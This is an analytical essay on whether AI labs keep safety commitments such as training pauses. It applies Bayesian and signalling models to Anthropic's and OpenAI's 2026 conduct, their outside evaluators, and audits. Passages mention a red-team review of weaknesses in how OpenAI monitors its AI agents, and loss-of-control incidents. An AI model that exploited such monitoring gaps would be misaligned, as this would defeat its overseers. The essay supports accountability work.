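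It is unclear how much this cost Anthropic. The contract itself was small, worth about a quarter of one percent of the $81 billion the company raised nine months later. The loss of business with military contractors could be much larger, but no public figure exists for it. In February, Anthropic's leaders couldn't have known that a judge would block many of the measures or that the stock market listing would go so well. They were risking a long fight with their own government while a competitor took over the customer. An outsider can reasonably call that a high expected cost, with more confidence than for any of the pauses.

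The refusal also benefited Anthropic. It showed the public that the company would turn down money on principle, which probably helped it recruit the kind of people Amodei describes. These benefits may have been large, but a company interested only in its image could have found a less dangerous way to improve it.

The two courts disagreed about why the government had acted, which affects how much of Anthropic's losses to attribute to its refusal. Lin found that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising them. On that view, some of the losses came from the criticism, and Anthropic might have kept its limits and lost less if it had stayed quiet. The appeals court found that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term that it considered essential. If so, the losses followed from the limits themselves, and Anthropic could probably have avoided most of them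 by giving way, which it still had not done more than seven months later.

Whether this counts as a kept commitment depends on whether a usage limit is a commitment. The terms specified what Anthropic would not allow before anyone demanded that it relax them, and the demand tested them. They also had a practical effect, since the appeals court noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing things that government users asked for. But the limits concern what customers do with a model, and no capability threshold triggered them. The dispute is best recorded in a separate row from the pauses, as a different kind of promise that Anthropic kept at great expense.

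### Whether one promise is evidence about another

Supporters of Anthropic could argue that the Pentagon dispute reveals the company's character. The leaders who refused the Pentagon would also decide whether to stop training a dangerous model, and they have shown that they can accept a large loss for a principle. If a lab has a single limit on the loss it will accept to keep any promise, the refusal would prove that Anthropic's limit is high for every promise it makes.

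A lab may be willing to give up more to keep some promises than others. In *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* (2002), George Downs and Michael Jones argued that countries have several reputations, because what they gain and lose by complying varies from one kind of agreement to another. A government can be scrupulous about trade and careless about human rights, so observers who know this will not conclude much about its commitment to human rights from its record on trade.

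Anthropic's conduct in February 2026 supports this view. That month, it refused to give up its usage limits but dropped its pledge to pause. This suggests that the company was more willing to lose a government customer than to commit to falling behind its rivals.

A sincere lab could have good reasons to give up a contract but not to pause training for long. Amodei believes that Anthropic can raise the industry's standards more effectively if it is the leading company. Anthropic can give up a contract and stay in the lead, but a long pause would threaten that lead. The conviction that led it to stand firm against the Pentagon might therefore also be a reason for it to keep training.

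The two-type model can include this doubt. Let t be the probability that the same underlying trait decides both promises. If it doesn't, suppose the lab's type on usage limits is an independent draw with even odds, so that the chance of an expensive keep there is 55%. The likelihood ratio for the pause commitment is then

**(0.90t + 0.55(1 − t)) / (0.20t + 0.55(1 − t))**

The ratio is the full 4.5 when t is 1, 1.9 when t is 0.5, and 1.5 when t is 0.3. When t is 0, the ratio is 1, which means no evidence. Suppose a lab has kept its commitments three times when doing so required little sacrifice. An outsider who set t at 0.3 would raise the probability that the pause commitment is robust from 54% to 63%, compared with 84% if t were 1.

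The right value of t depends on how similar the promises are. It should be close to 1 for a future demand from another government to use Claude for surveillance, because the decision would be almost the same. For a promise to stop training while a rival catches up, 0.3 seems more reasonable, and the pledge that Anthropic dropped that February is a reason not to go much higher.

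## Signs that separate robust from opportunistic commitments

Labs rarely face situations where keeping a promise would hurt them, so an outsider also has to look at how a lab behaves around its promises, such as whether it wrote down beforehand what would trigger the commitment and whether it let anyone check the outcome. Such a sign is informative only if a lab with a robust commitment is much more likely to show it than a lab with an opportunistic one (a likelihood ratio well above 1). Every frontier lab employs safety researchers and says it takes the risks seriously, so neither fact helps tell them apart.

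### Costly signals

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains when a sign can separate two types of people. Suppose a productive worker is worth 2 to an employer and an unproductive one is worth 1, but employers can't tell them apart. They pay 2 to anyone with a degree and 1 to everyone else. The degree doesn't make either worker more productive, but earning it takes effort equivalent to 0.75 in wages for the productive worker and 1.5 for the unproductive one. Since the degree raises wages by 1, only the productive worker finds it worth earning. If it took both workers 0.75 in effort, both would earn it and employers still couldn't tell them apart.

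A good sign therefore has to be more of a burden for a lab that breaks its promises than for one that keeps them. Suppose any lab gains 10 from being trusted and loses 4, in staff time and secrecy, by letting in outside evaluators. A lab that keeps its promises loses only the 4, so it lets them in. A lab that breaks its promises also has a 50% chance of being caught, which would lose it another 20. Its total expected loss is 14, more than the 10 it would gain, so it keeps them out. But if labs can veto what the evaluators publish, the risk of exposure disappears. Both labs then let the evaluators in, and their presence no longer shows which lab keeps its promises.

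In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways a government can show that it means a threat or a promise. It can sink costs by spending money it will not get back whatever happens next, for example by mobilising troops. Or it can tie its hands by making a public statement that will lose it support at home if it backs down. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this also makes war more likely.

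The weeks a lab loses by pausing are evidence of what it was willing to give up at the time, but they give it no new reason to behave well next year. A written promise does give it a reason, provided that people will punish the lab for breaking or withdrawing it. Anthropic lost some trust when it withdrew its pledge to pause, but the prospect of that loss was evidently not enough to stop the company.

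*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applies these ideas to AI. It also discusses instalment costs, which continue for years, and reducible costs, which a company incurs at the start but may later recover. One of its examples is Anthropic's decision to hold back its first Claude chatbot until another company had released a similar product, which meant giving up early revenue. The paper contrasts this with OpenAI's detailed account of GPT-4's risks, which made less impression because OpenAI had launched ChatGPT a few months earlier and set off a rush among its rivals. When it held Claude back, Anthropic was a small company with no product on sale, so the decision is weak evidence of how it behaves now.

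### Signs in the promise itself

A lab that writes down a trigger and a response in advance can't wait to see what is convenient and then call that its safety policy. But it can fake this sign of robustness by choosing a trigger that will never occur or a response it would have made anyway. It can also write the commitment after learning how the test will turn out, which outsiders can sometimes detect by comparing dates.

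Anthropic's rule of waiting 14 days before using a stronger model for research on its successors shows that a modest written rule can matter more than a pause that makes headlines. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, modelled the rule's effects in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). It estimated that following the rule throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research would delay full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. But Anthropic has adopted the rule only as an experiment, so it can drop the rule without breaking its word.

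A promise should also specify how a pause ends. If a pause ends on a fixed date, the lab resumes whether or not anything has become safer. *Coordinated Pausing*, published by GovAI, proposes that developers resume only when they reach certain safety thresholds. This makes it harder for a lab to present a gap in its schedule as a pause, because the lab can't be sure beforehand how long it will have to wait. But the criterion is useful only if the lab could fail it. OpenAI's condition for ending its September pause was its own confidence in its safeguards, which hardly meets that standard.

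Toner and Steven Adler disagreed about the pauses of summer 2026 partly over this question. Axios reported that Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the company's August pause a positive sign and a possible guide for the future. She argued that pacing means labs give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to, rather than delay for a fixed period. Her praise is somewhat more credible because her 2023 paper compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic.

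Adler also welcomed the pauses, but he wanted predictable and verifiable pacing, not only ad hoc decisions. He told Nolan that companies also need to spend the extra time on serious preventative controls, "which still seem to be missing". A lab could satisfy both Toner and Adler by publishing its safety standard in advance and leaving the resumption date open. The pause would last as long as the work required, and outsiders would know what the lab had to achieve before resuming.

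The remaining sign in a commitment's text is a limit on how the lab can change it. A lab can't quietly drop a promise if it needs someone else's consent or has to give notice. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before it launched Claude Opus 4. With a six-month notice period, the older standard would still have applied at launch. A consent requirement is easier to fake than a notice period, because a lab can choose people who will agree. Anthropic withdrew its pause pledge even though it needed board approval to do so. The board may have examined the change carefully and agreed with it, but outsiders can't distinguish that from weak oversight. A promise in a contract would be harder to drop, since the other party could sue.

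### Signs in how the lab acts

After a break-in, a company will fix its security flaws whatever it thinks about AI safety, so action before any incident is better evidence of a robust commitment. Roon, a pseudonymous AI commentator whom Nolan quotes, reacted to the summer pauses by asking the companies to act next time "before there's any absurd loss of control events".

Pressure can also come from inside the company. OpenAI had already lost several of the people responsible for safety, and Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, told Axios that more of its researchers would have left without a pause. Freedman considered OpenAI's effort legitimate, but a company that cared only about keeping its researchers would also have had a reason to pause. A lab may also know of an incident it has not disclosed, so an action that seems to come before any incident may be a response to one.

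A lab that stops while its rivals continue shows that it is willing to act without them, but a lab can imitate this by picking a moment when its rivals are unlikely to gain much. RogerDearnaley, in a comment under StanislavKrym's post, suggested that Anthropic had such a moment in November. He thought that Chinese companies were falling behind because American labs had made it harder to train on their models' outputs, and that OpenAI had lost about as much time as Anthropic to its own safety problems that autumn. These are one reader's impressions, but an outsider should check for such conditions before giving a lab credit for acting alone.

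Moving staff and computing power is harder to fake than an announcement, because many employees will notice if nothing changes. But a lab can still rename a team, move people whose project had just finished, or move them back after a month. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs report how they allocate their computing power, how much of their AI research AI itself performs, and how well they oversee their AI agents. Anthropic has published a first set of figures for itself, which can't show a shift on its own, though a regular series could if the company doesn't change what it counts as safety work.

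One sign of a robust commitment is that the lab discloses unflattering facts. The most informative disclosures are those that hurt the lab and that nobody else would have discovered. A lab can imitate this sign by admitting modest failures or leaving out the most uncomfortable part. The public version of Anthropic's August Risk Report stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public statement matched Anthropic's best guess but left out the company's doubt about whether it had passed a figure that mattered for one of its own thresholds.

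Outsiders learn of nearly all these signs from the lab itself, so confirmation by people the lab does not control is very valuable. It guards against outright false claims, and it is a signal of the kind Spence described, because a lab with something to hide has more to lose from it. A lab can weaken this check by choosing sympathetic reviewers, asking them narrow questions or keeping the right to edit their answers.

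### Whether Anthropic's November delay was real

Archimedes worried that the six-week delay was "safety-washing", in which a company presents a natural gap between training runs as a safety measure. Amodei's wording makes the simplest version of this unlikely. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei writes that Anthropic delayed the work "from November to January", which implies that it had planned to start in November. If it had no such plan, the statement was false, not just flattering. Anthropic had been a listed company for 11 days, and investors can sue over false statements that affect a share price. The people who would have run the training would also have known that the statement was false.

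Another possibility is that the November start became unrealistic for ordinary reasons, such as late hardware or unfinished data, as often happens with big technical projects, and the company then decided to use the time for safety work. Amodei could honestly describe the result as a delay for safety, although Anthropic would have lost most of those weeks anyway.

| Evidence | If the delay was real | If it was a relabelled gap | Who could see it |
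|---|---|---|---|
| Schedules written before the decision | Training due to start in November, with hardware and data ready | No November start, or one that had already slipped | Anthropic's staff, and evaluators who get the documents |
| Computing power | Anthropic reassigned hardware it had reserved for pretraining | The hardware did what Anthropic had always planned | Anthropic's staff and evaluators, and perhaps its cloud suppliers in part |
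| Staffing | People left unfinished work and stayed away from it | People between projects moved, and soon moved back | Anthropic's staff and evaluators |
| January | Anthropic extends the delay if it has not met its standard | Training starts as soon as the team is ready | Everyone, if Anthropic announces it |

An evaluator would need to compare what Anthropic had planned in October with what happened. Knowing how Anthropic used its hardware in December would not settle the matter alone, because the company would probably have kept it busy refining existing models or serving customers either way. The staffing evidence is a little better, because Rojas reports that Anthropic did not move only pretraining staff.

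The next public evidence should come in January. Ortutay reports Amodei as saying that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by then. An extension would make the relabelled gap explanation much less plausible, because a natural gap would probably have closed by that point. A start in January would be harder to interpret, because Anthropic might have completed the safety work in six weeks or might never have intended to wait longer. Amodei refers to "a higher standard of alignment and security" without defining it in that passage, so outsiders have little to compare the results with. Anthropic could fix this by publishing the standard, and its evidence of having met it, before training begins.

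Another commenter, Jacob Young, thought that someone would blow the whistle if the company was using the announcement as cover to race ahead. His hope is reasonable because more than 100 employees changed jobs and many others must know the old schedule. But people who know it may own shares and have signed confidentiality agreements. Silence in the first days after the announcement is very weak evidence of good faith, though it would be stronger evidence after a year in which some of those people had left.

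Anthropic probably had planned to start in November and moved the date. Lying about something so specific, when so many people would have known it was false, would have been a reckless way to gain a little goodwill. It is much less certain that safety was the only reason for the delay, or that the whole six weeks were a sacrifice.

A real delay can also have little effect. In Lifland's model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days because Anthropic's other research continues, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. If the figure is roughly right, the delay is more useful as evidence of Anthropic's willingness to stop than as protection against the dangers.

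### How far outside confirmation has got

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called embedded evaluators "the key step for *verifiability*" of any promise to slow down. These evaluators are outsiders who work inside a lab with roughly an employee's access. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that they would have offices, badges and company laptops. Sam Altman called the proposal a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same.

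METR's terms at Anthropic have improved since then. METR (2026) had ten business days to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release on 1 September, and Anthropic provided benchmark scores and other information. Anthropic could edit METR's draft summary of its findings before METR approved the final text, so readers could not tell which sentences the company had changed.

METR had better terms for a longer study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on training, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment and had sole control of its conclusions, but according to Brinsa it neither asked for nor received access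 to the unreleased models.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the study, and METR could tell readers when it did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers go faster. The public therefore got METR's judgement without it.

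The embedded team has the widest access so far. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, announced that METR had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) says six people have workspace and equipment at the company. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that they can publish their conclusions without an Anthropic veto, though EconoTimes notes that the company can still require them to redact some sensitive findings. METR might therefore be able to tell the public that the November delay was genuine but not show the schedule that proved it.

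METR has not yet had the chance to do this in its published work, because its long study ended a month before Amodei announced the delay. Bot Mutiny also reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. That check would have given a useful baseline for judging what changed in November. There may be a harmless explanation, and Anthropic regards its computing data as commercially sensitive. But Anthropic has also proposed that embedded evaluators monitor how labs allocate computing power, and outsiders should watch whether the new team is allowed to do that.

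METR has also investigated the incidents of 2026. In August it published its study of the Hugging Face breach, with an appendix on its methods. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on the study, concedes that METR withheld its prompts and code, but thinks a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as she can. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI looking for weaknesses in how it monitors its AI agents, and reported several. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working systems, but according to Bot Mutiny, METR has not verified the fixes. To investigate Anthropic's own break-ins, METR has eight weeks of access to transcripts and staff. Anthropic has said in general that METR will publish its risk assessments, which presumably includes the results of this investigation.

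Outside auditors will be the newest check. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may be in place before the standards they should audit against are settled. The hiring deadline does not by itself give auditors the right to see a training schedule or publish what they find. Until their rights to access and publish are known, an outsider should treat the agreement only as a plan to confirm that the companies are keeping their commitments.

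### How independent the evaluators are

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic could not take away. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Bot Mutiny adds that one member of METR's team at Anthropic had received a job offer from the company and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague review that person's work.

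Critics are right about METR's authority, since Anthropic invited METR in and can ask it to leave. METR has also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. But its record doesn't suggest that Anthropic controls its conclusions. In May, METR (2026) published a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, agreeing that the risk was very low but finding the evidence inadequate to establish this. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) went further and publicly disputed whether the company's models had stayed below an early warning threshold.

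Those disagreements were about how to interpret evidence. METR has not yet had to announce that Anthropic broke a promise and concealed it, which would test its independence much harder. For now, METR's confirmation is considerably stronger evidence than Anthropic's word, but weaker than confirmation from an inspector Anthropic could not remove.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove, so evaluators should concentrate on producing evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Her argument applies to half of what Amodei wrote about the delay. An auditor couldn't confirm that Anthropic reached "a higher standard of alignment" unless the company defined the standard, but could easily confirm that it had scheduled a training run for November, and could probably say so without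 revealing anything useful to a competitor.

### Signs that labs perform for show

Once outsiders publish a list of signs, labs can set out to display them. An opportunistic lab could announce a pause when nothing had gone wrong, move some staff, admit a few mistakes and invite evaluators in. Outsiders who checked for each sign would then be measuring the lab's knowledge of the list rather than the robustness of its commitment.

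Some signs of commitment are much easier to produce for show than others, and endorsing a proposal is the easiest. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter within hours of its publication, but the letter asked the government to help build a way of slowing AI development, and signing it didn't require either company to slow down. Admissions and statistics are also fairly easy to produce for show when the lab chooses which mistakes to admit and how to define the numbers.

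Signs that depend on time are harder to fake. A lab can't backdate a trigger to two years before it needed one, at least if outsiders have kept copies of its old policies. It can pretend that a planned gap is a pause, but if it extends the pause for another three months while its rivals train new models, it loses those months. An opportunistic lab might still accept that loss for the sake of its reputation.

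Outside access remains hard to fake only if the evaluators choose what to examine and can publish what they find. A lab that knows the questions in advance can prepare its answers, so evaluators should keep some of their checks unannounced, for example by asking in February for the training schedule as it stood in October. A lab would also find it harder to use evaluators for show if it could not dismiss them at will. Amodei has proposed that the law require all frontier companies to admit embedded evaluators. Before such a law exists, a lab could show it was serious by signing a contract that kept its evaluators in place for several years, even when it might want to remove them.

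## A complete assessment worked through with numbers

Suppose a lab has promised to stop training whenever a model passes a stated capability threshold, and to resume only when listed safeguards are in place. A government institute tests every model the lab trains, so outsiders know that the lab's models have passed the threshold five times. The first three times, the safeguards were almost ready, and the lab stopped for a few days. The fourth time, it stopped for three months while a rival released a stronger model. The fifth time, the safeguards would again have taken months to build, and the lab never told anyone whether it had stopped.

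The lab has therefore kept its commitment three times when doing so was easy and once when it was hard. In a fifth case, the commitment applied and would have been hard to keep, and the lab said nothing publicly. All the inputs below are illustrative, and nobody has measured most of them for a real lab.

### From 0.83 to 0.40

Someone who counts only the outcomes the lab announced finds that it kept its commitment four times out of four. Laplace's rule of succession then gives a 0.83 probability that the lab will keep it next time.

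In the two-type cost model, a robust lab keeps a promise that requires a large sacrifice 90% of the time, and an opportunistic lab does so 20% of the time. The starting odds between the two are even. The four times the lab kept its commitment raise the odds that the commitment is robust to about 5.3 to 1, a probability of 0.84. The chance that the lab will keep it the next time doing so requires a large sacrifice is then 0.79.

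The next trigger is silent, meaning the public doesn't learn whether the lab kept its commitment. Suppose the public hears about 90% of keeps (a = 0.9) and 10% of breaches (b = 0.1). The probability of silence after an expensive trigger is then 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 for a robust lab and 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74 for an opportunistic one. The likelihood ratio is 0.18/0.74, or 0.24, which lowers the odds that the commitment is robust to about 1.3 to 1. That is a probability of 0.56, and the probability that the lab keeps its commitment at an expensive trigger is now 0.59.

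The four publicly known cases in which the lab kept its commitment need no discount for selective disclosure, because the institute has counted how many times the commitment was triggered. As long as both types of lab announce the same share of the cases in which they keep a commitment, that share cancels out of the ratio. Without an independent count, the four cases would be weaker evidence.

Finally, suppose the promise has a 0.80 chance of still standing at the next expensive trigger, and the lab then has a 0.85 chance of recognising the trigger. Reliability is 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.59, or about 0.40.

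| Step | Probability that the commitment is robust | Chance of a keep next time |
|---|---|---|
| Count the visible keeps | – | 0.83 |
| Allow for cost | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Add the silent trigger | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Allow for a changed promise or a missed trigger | 0.56 | **0.40** |

The silent trigger and the last step each lower the estimate by almost 0.2. The three times the lab kept its commitment when doing so was easy make up three quarters of the visible record, but they barely change the estimate, which would be 0.38 without them.

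### Which inputs matter most

The table changes one input at a time and leaves the rest alone.

| Input | Value used | Values tried | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability that the commitment is robust | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.31 to 0.49 |
| Chance that the promise still stands | 0.80 | 0.50 to 0.95 | 0.25 to 0.48 |
| Chance that the lab recognises the trigger | 0.85 | 0.60 to 0.95 | 0.29 to 0.45 |
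| Chance that the "expensive" keep really was expensive | 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.29 to 0.40 |
| Share of keeps that become public (a) | 0.9 | 1 down to 0.5 | 0.33 to 0.51 |
| Share of breaches that become public (b) | 0.1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.40 to 0.44 |

The result depends most on the chance that the promise still stands, and the range tried for it assumes an outsider can estimate that chance more precisely than the evidence allows. The actual history of pause promises at Anthropic and OpenAI, with one withdrawal in 5.4 years, is consistent with anything from a 17% to a 98% chance that a promise lasts two years. Varying that chance alone between those limits would put reliability anywhere between 0.09 and 0.49.

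This factor and the chance of recognition also limit how high the reliability estimate can go. Even if the outsider became certain that the commitment was robust, the estimate would be only 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.90, or 0.61. If the lab kept its promise at the next twenty triggers, the estimate still couldn't rise above 0.61 unless the outsider also became more confident that the lab would leave the promise unchanged and notice when it applied.

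The value of b matters little here. Even if half of all breaches came out, silence would still be three times as likely from an opportunistic lab as from a robust one. Silence would be uninformative only if b matched a at 0.9, and reliability would then be 0.54. The outsider should put more effort into estimating a, because a lab that announces only half its keeps often has an innocent reason for being silent, and its reliability comes out at 0.51.

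The table leaves out one guess, the 20% chance that an opportunistic lab keeps an expensive promise. Raising it to 50% gives a reliability of 0.46, and lowering it to 10% gives 0.45. Both changes raise the estimate, the first because even an opportunistic lab is then fairly likely to stop, and the second because the three-month stop is then much stronger evidence that the lab isn't opportunistic. The 20% used here happens to be close to the value least favourable to the lab.

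With the prior and the chances of survival and recognition all at their worst values, the result is 0.13. With all three at their best, it is 0.65. Errors in the three estimates are probably related, which makes them more likely to all fall in the same direction than if they were independent.

### Treating the factors as independent

The calculation assumes that a robust lab and an opportunistic one are equally likely to leave the promise in force and to recognise when it has been triggered. In practice, an opportunistic lab has more reason to rewrite the promise before it applies, or to keep asking for better evidence that the model has passed the threshold.

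This simplification makes the estimate too low if 0.80 and 0.85 are fair averages over both types, because the promises that survive both stages belong disproportionately to labs that would keep them. The average chance of getting through both stages is the product, 0.68. Suppose that chance is 85% at a robust lab and 46% at an opportunistic one, which still averages 0.68. Reliability is then 0.56 × 0.85 × 0.90 + 0.44 × 0.46 × 0.20, or 0.47.

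The estimate could be too high if the two figures describe only a robust lab and the outsider has applied them to both types. But this error can't exceed 0.06, because an opportunistic lab contributes only 0.44 × 0.68 × 0.20 to the total.

A larger error in that direction comes from ignoring how much keeping a promise would hurt the lab. As Karnofsky notes, Anthropic could always revise away key commitments that its rivals didn't match. Keeping a commitment hurts most under those conditions, so a survival rate averaged over all triggers is too high for the ones that would hurt the lab most. If the invented lab's promise had only a 0.60 chance of surviving until one of those triggers, reliability would fall to 0.30. The two errors partly cancel, and outsiders have no good way to tell which is bigger.

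### What one more observation would do

| New information | Probability that the commitment is robust | Keeping rate | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| Another expensive keep, confirmed from outside | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Another keep, with even odds that it was cheap | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| An expensive breach | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| A second expensive silent trigger | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
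| An amendment adding an exception that will apply 40% of the time | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| Proof that the old silent trigger was a keep | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Proof that the old silent trigger was a breach | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.33 |

The lab gains more than twice as much from keeping its commitment again, when that means giving up something valuable, if outsiders confirm that it did. So if it really did stop training, it has a selfish reason to let evaluators see its training schedule.

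The amendment lowers the reliability estimate almost as much as a breach does, even though it doesn't change the keeping rate. This row is calculated as if the amendment were no evidence about the lab's type. If opportunistic labs add such exceptions twice as often as robust ones, the probability of "robust" also drops to 0.39 and reliability to 0.19. Many amendments have a sensible explanation, so an outsider should make this second adjustment only with some reason to believe that opportunistic labs do add them twice as often.

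The last two rows are the most useful in practice, because nobody has to wait for another dangerous model to find out which one applies. On these numbers, there is a 29% chance that the lab stopped at the fifth trigger. Finding out would move the estimate to 0.59 if it stopped and 0.33 if it didn't. A journalist or legislator who can ask the lab only one question should ask what it did in that case rather than what it would do next time.

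One more case would not settle which type of lab this is. If the lab broke its commitment in another expensive test, there would still be a 14% chance that the commitment is robust, and if it was confirmed to have kept it, there would still be a 15% chance that it isn't. Two more such breaches, or two more confirmed cases of keeping it, would make the outsider more than 95% sure which type of lab this is.

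### What public evidence can fill in for Anthropic and OpenAI

The cases are the easiest input, and there are very few. Anthropic has kept one commitment with a written trigger when doing so took little sacrifice. Starting from even odds, that case raises the estimated chance that it would keep one requiring a large sacrifice from 0.55 to 0.56. Adding the Pentagon dispute, and assuming a 0.3 chance that the same trait decides both kinds of promise, raises it to 0.63. Both figures come almost entirely from the prior and the assumed behaviour of the two types.

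OpenAI's figure depends on how the outsider reads one clause of its framework. If the partial pause on Astra counts as keeping the commitment, with even odds that doing so required a major sacrifice, the probability that the commitment is robust rises from 50% to 63%. If a strict reading makes the pause a breach, the probability falls to 14%. Studying the clause's wording carefully would therefore improve the estimate more than any refinement of the arithmetic.

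Other successes on the public record add little evidence. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company met a goal, due on 1 January 2027, of building an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of its bug-bounty participants. This was an achievement, since Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" of succeeding. But Anthropic chose the goal, wanted the result anyway and graded itself, and the goal did not commit it to stopping anything.

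An outsider can estimate survival by counting the changes in Anthropic's log, but the count supports only a very wide range. Any survival figure for OpenAI's newer safety practices would be a guess for now, because OpenAI calls safety cases for training runs an "aspirational north star" and expects its guidelines to evolve.

Recognition is mostly guesswork too. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The company revised its threshold for automated research again in July 2026 and conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under the revision, a model does not cross the threshold if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. Zinner reports that the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before Anthropic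 declared the threshold met, says that this model had not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the declaration rested on future models. But Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing forecasts for those models, so outsiders can't check the judgement.

Nobody outside the labs knows a or b. Under Anthropic's policy, if a staff member's report of noncompliance proves correct and involves a material safety risk, the company will promptly tell its board and "may provide public notice". That leaves b largely at the company's discretion. The policy also provides for a roughly annual outside review of whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not of whether its decisions were good. The review should raise b for missed deadlines and skipped steps.

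There is slightly more evidence about a. Rojas reports that Amodei's November essay disclosed two restrictions besides the pretraining delay. Anthropic had held back general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved, and had limited internal use of one model pending more tests. If outsiders first learned of these restrictions from the essay, that is another sign that Anthropic doesn't promptly announce everything that reflects well on it, which would make its silences less suspicious.

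Any estimate of what the lab lost is a guess within limits. According to Rojas, Anthropic has continued its smaller-scale research during the delay and expects this to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. The net loss is therefore smaller than the delay, but Anthropic has not said by how much, and six weeks is only the minimum delay.

The next test with a set date requires little sacrifice. Anthropic has promised a risk report every three to six months, so the successor to the August report is due by mid-February 2027. If we generously count punctuality in full as evidence about promises to stop work, publishing on time would raise Anthropic's keeping rate at a trigger that requires a large sacrifice from 0.56 to 0.57, and missing the deadline would lower it to 0.44.

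### How to report the estimate

A single number for "how trustworthy the lab is" would hide most of what matters. The invented lab has a reliability of about 0.40 at an expensive trigger, but the same inputs give 0.63 at a cheap one. An estimate should therefore name the promise, the version of the text, the cost level and the period it covers. For the invented lab, a fair report might read:

> If a model passes the threshold in the next two years and the missing safeguards would take months to build, there is about a 40% chance that the lab will stop training as its current policy promises. Changing any one assumption within reason puts the estimate between 25% and 50%. The biggest uncertainty is whether the promise will still be in force. We started from even odds that the lab would reliably keep an expensive promise, and we know of one case where such a promise was triggered, but the lab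 has not disclosed the outcome.

The range comes from varying the inputs one at a time, so the report shouldn't call it a 95% interval. Reporting more than one decimal place would also be misleading.

Identifying the exact promise can considerably change the question being assessed. Anthropic's policy now contains no general promise to "pause if its models became dangerous", which is what an outsider might ask about. The closest is a promise in the appendix to delay when Anthropic has a highly capable model and a clear lead. Anthropic defines "highly capable" by the automated research threshold, so its November declaration arguably meets the first half of the condition. But the promised delay lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", so Anthropic would never have to fall behind to keep the promise. Even if someone could show that this promise was highly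 reliable, that would not be a reason to expect Anthropic to stop while a rival overtook it.

### Two ways to overclaim

The invented lab has stopped every time we know of, even when it lost three months, but that doesn't mean we can count on it to stop again. Nobody knows the outcome of one trigger, and the promise may not still be there next time. Even certainty that the commitment was robust would justify only 61% confidence that the lab would stop again. Readers could make a similar mistake with Amodei's statement that Anthropic's "track record validates the overall strategy." Amodei was defending a strategy of leading the industry by example. A reader who takes the statement as evidence that Anthropic would make a long stop at great sacrifice is going well beyond the record, which contains one commitment kept at little sacrifice.

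Even if the silent case turned out to be a breach, the promise's reliability would be 33%, which is poor but far from worthless. Calling the promise worthless on the grounds that the lab stops only when stopping is easy and hid the case that mattered treats silence as proof of a breach and ignores the three-month stop. The difference between 33% and 40% probably doesn't matter to someone deciding whether to support a law that compels labs to stop, so there is no need to exaggerate.

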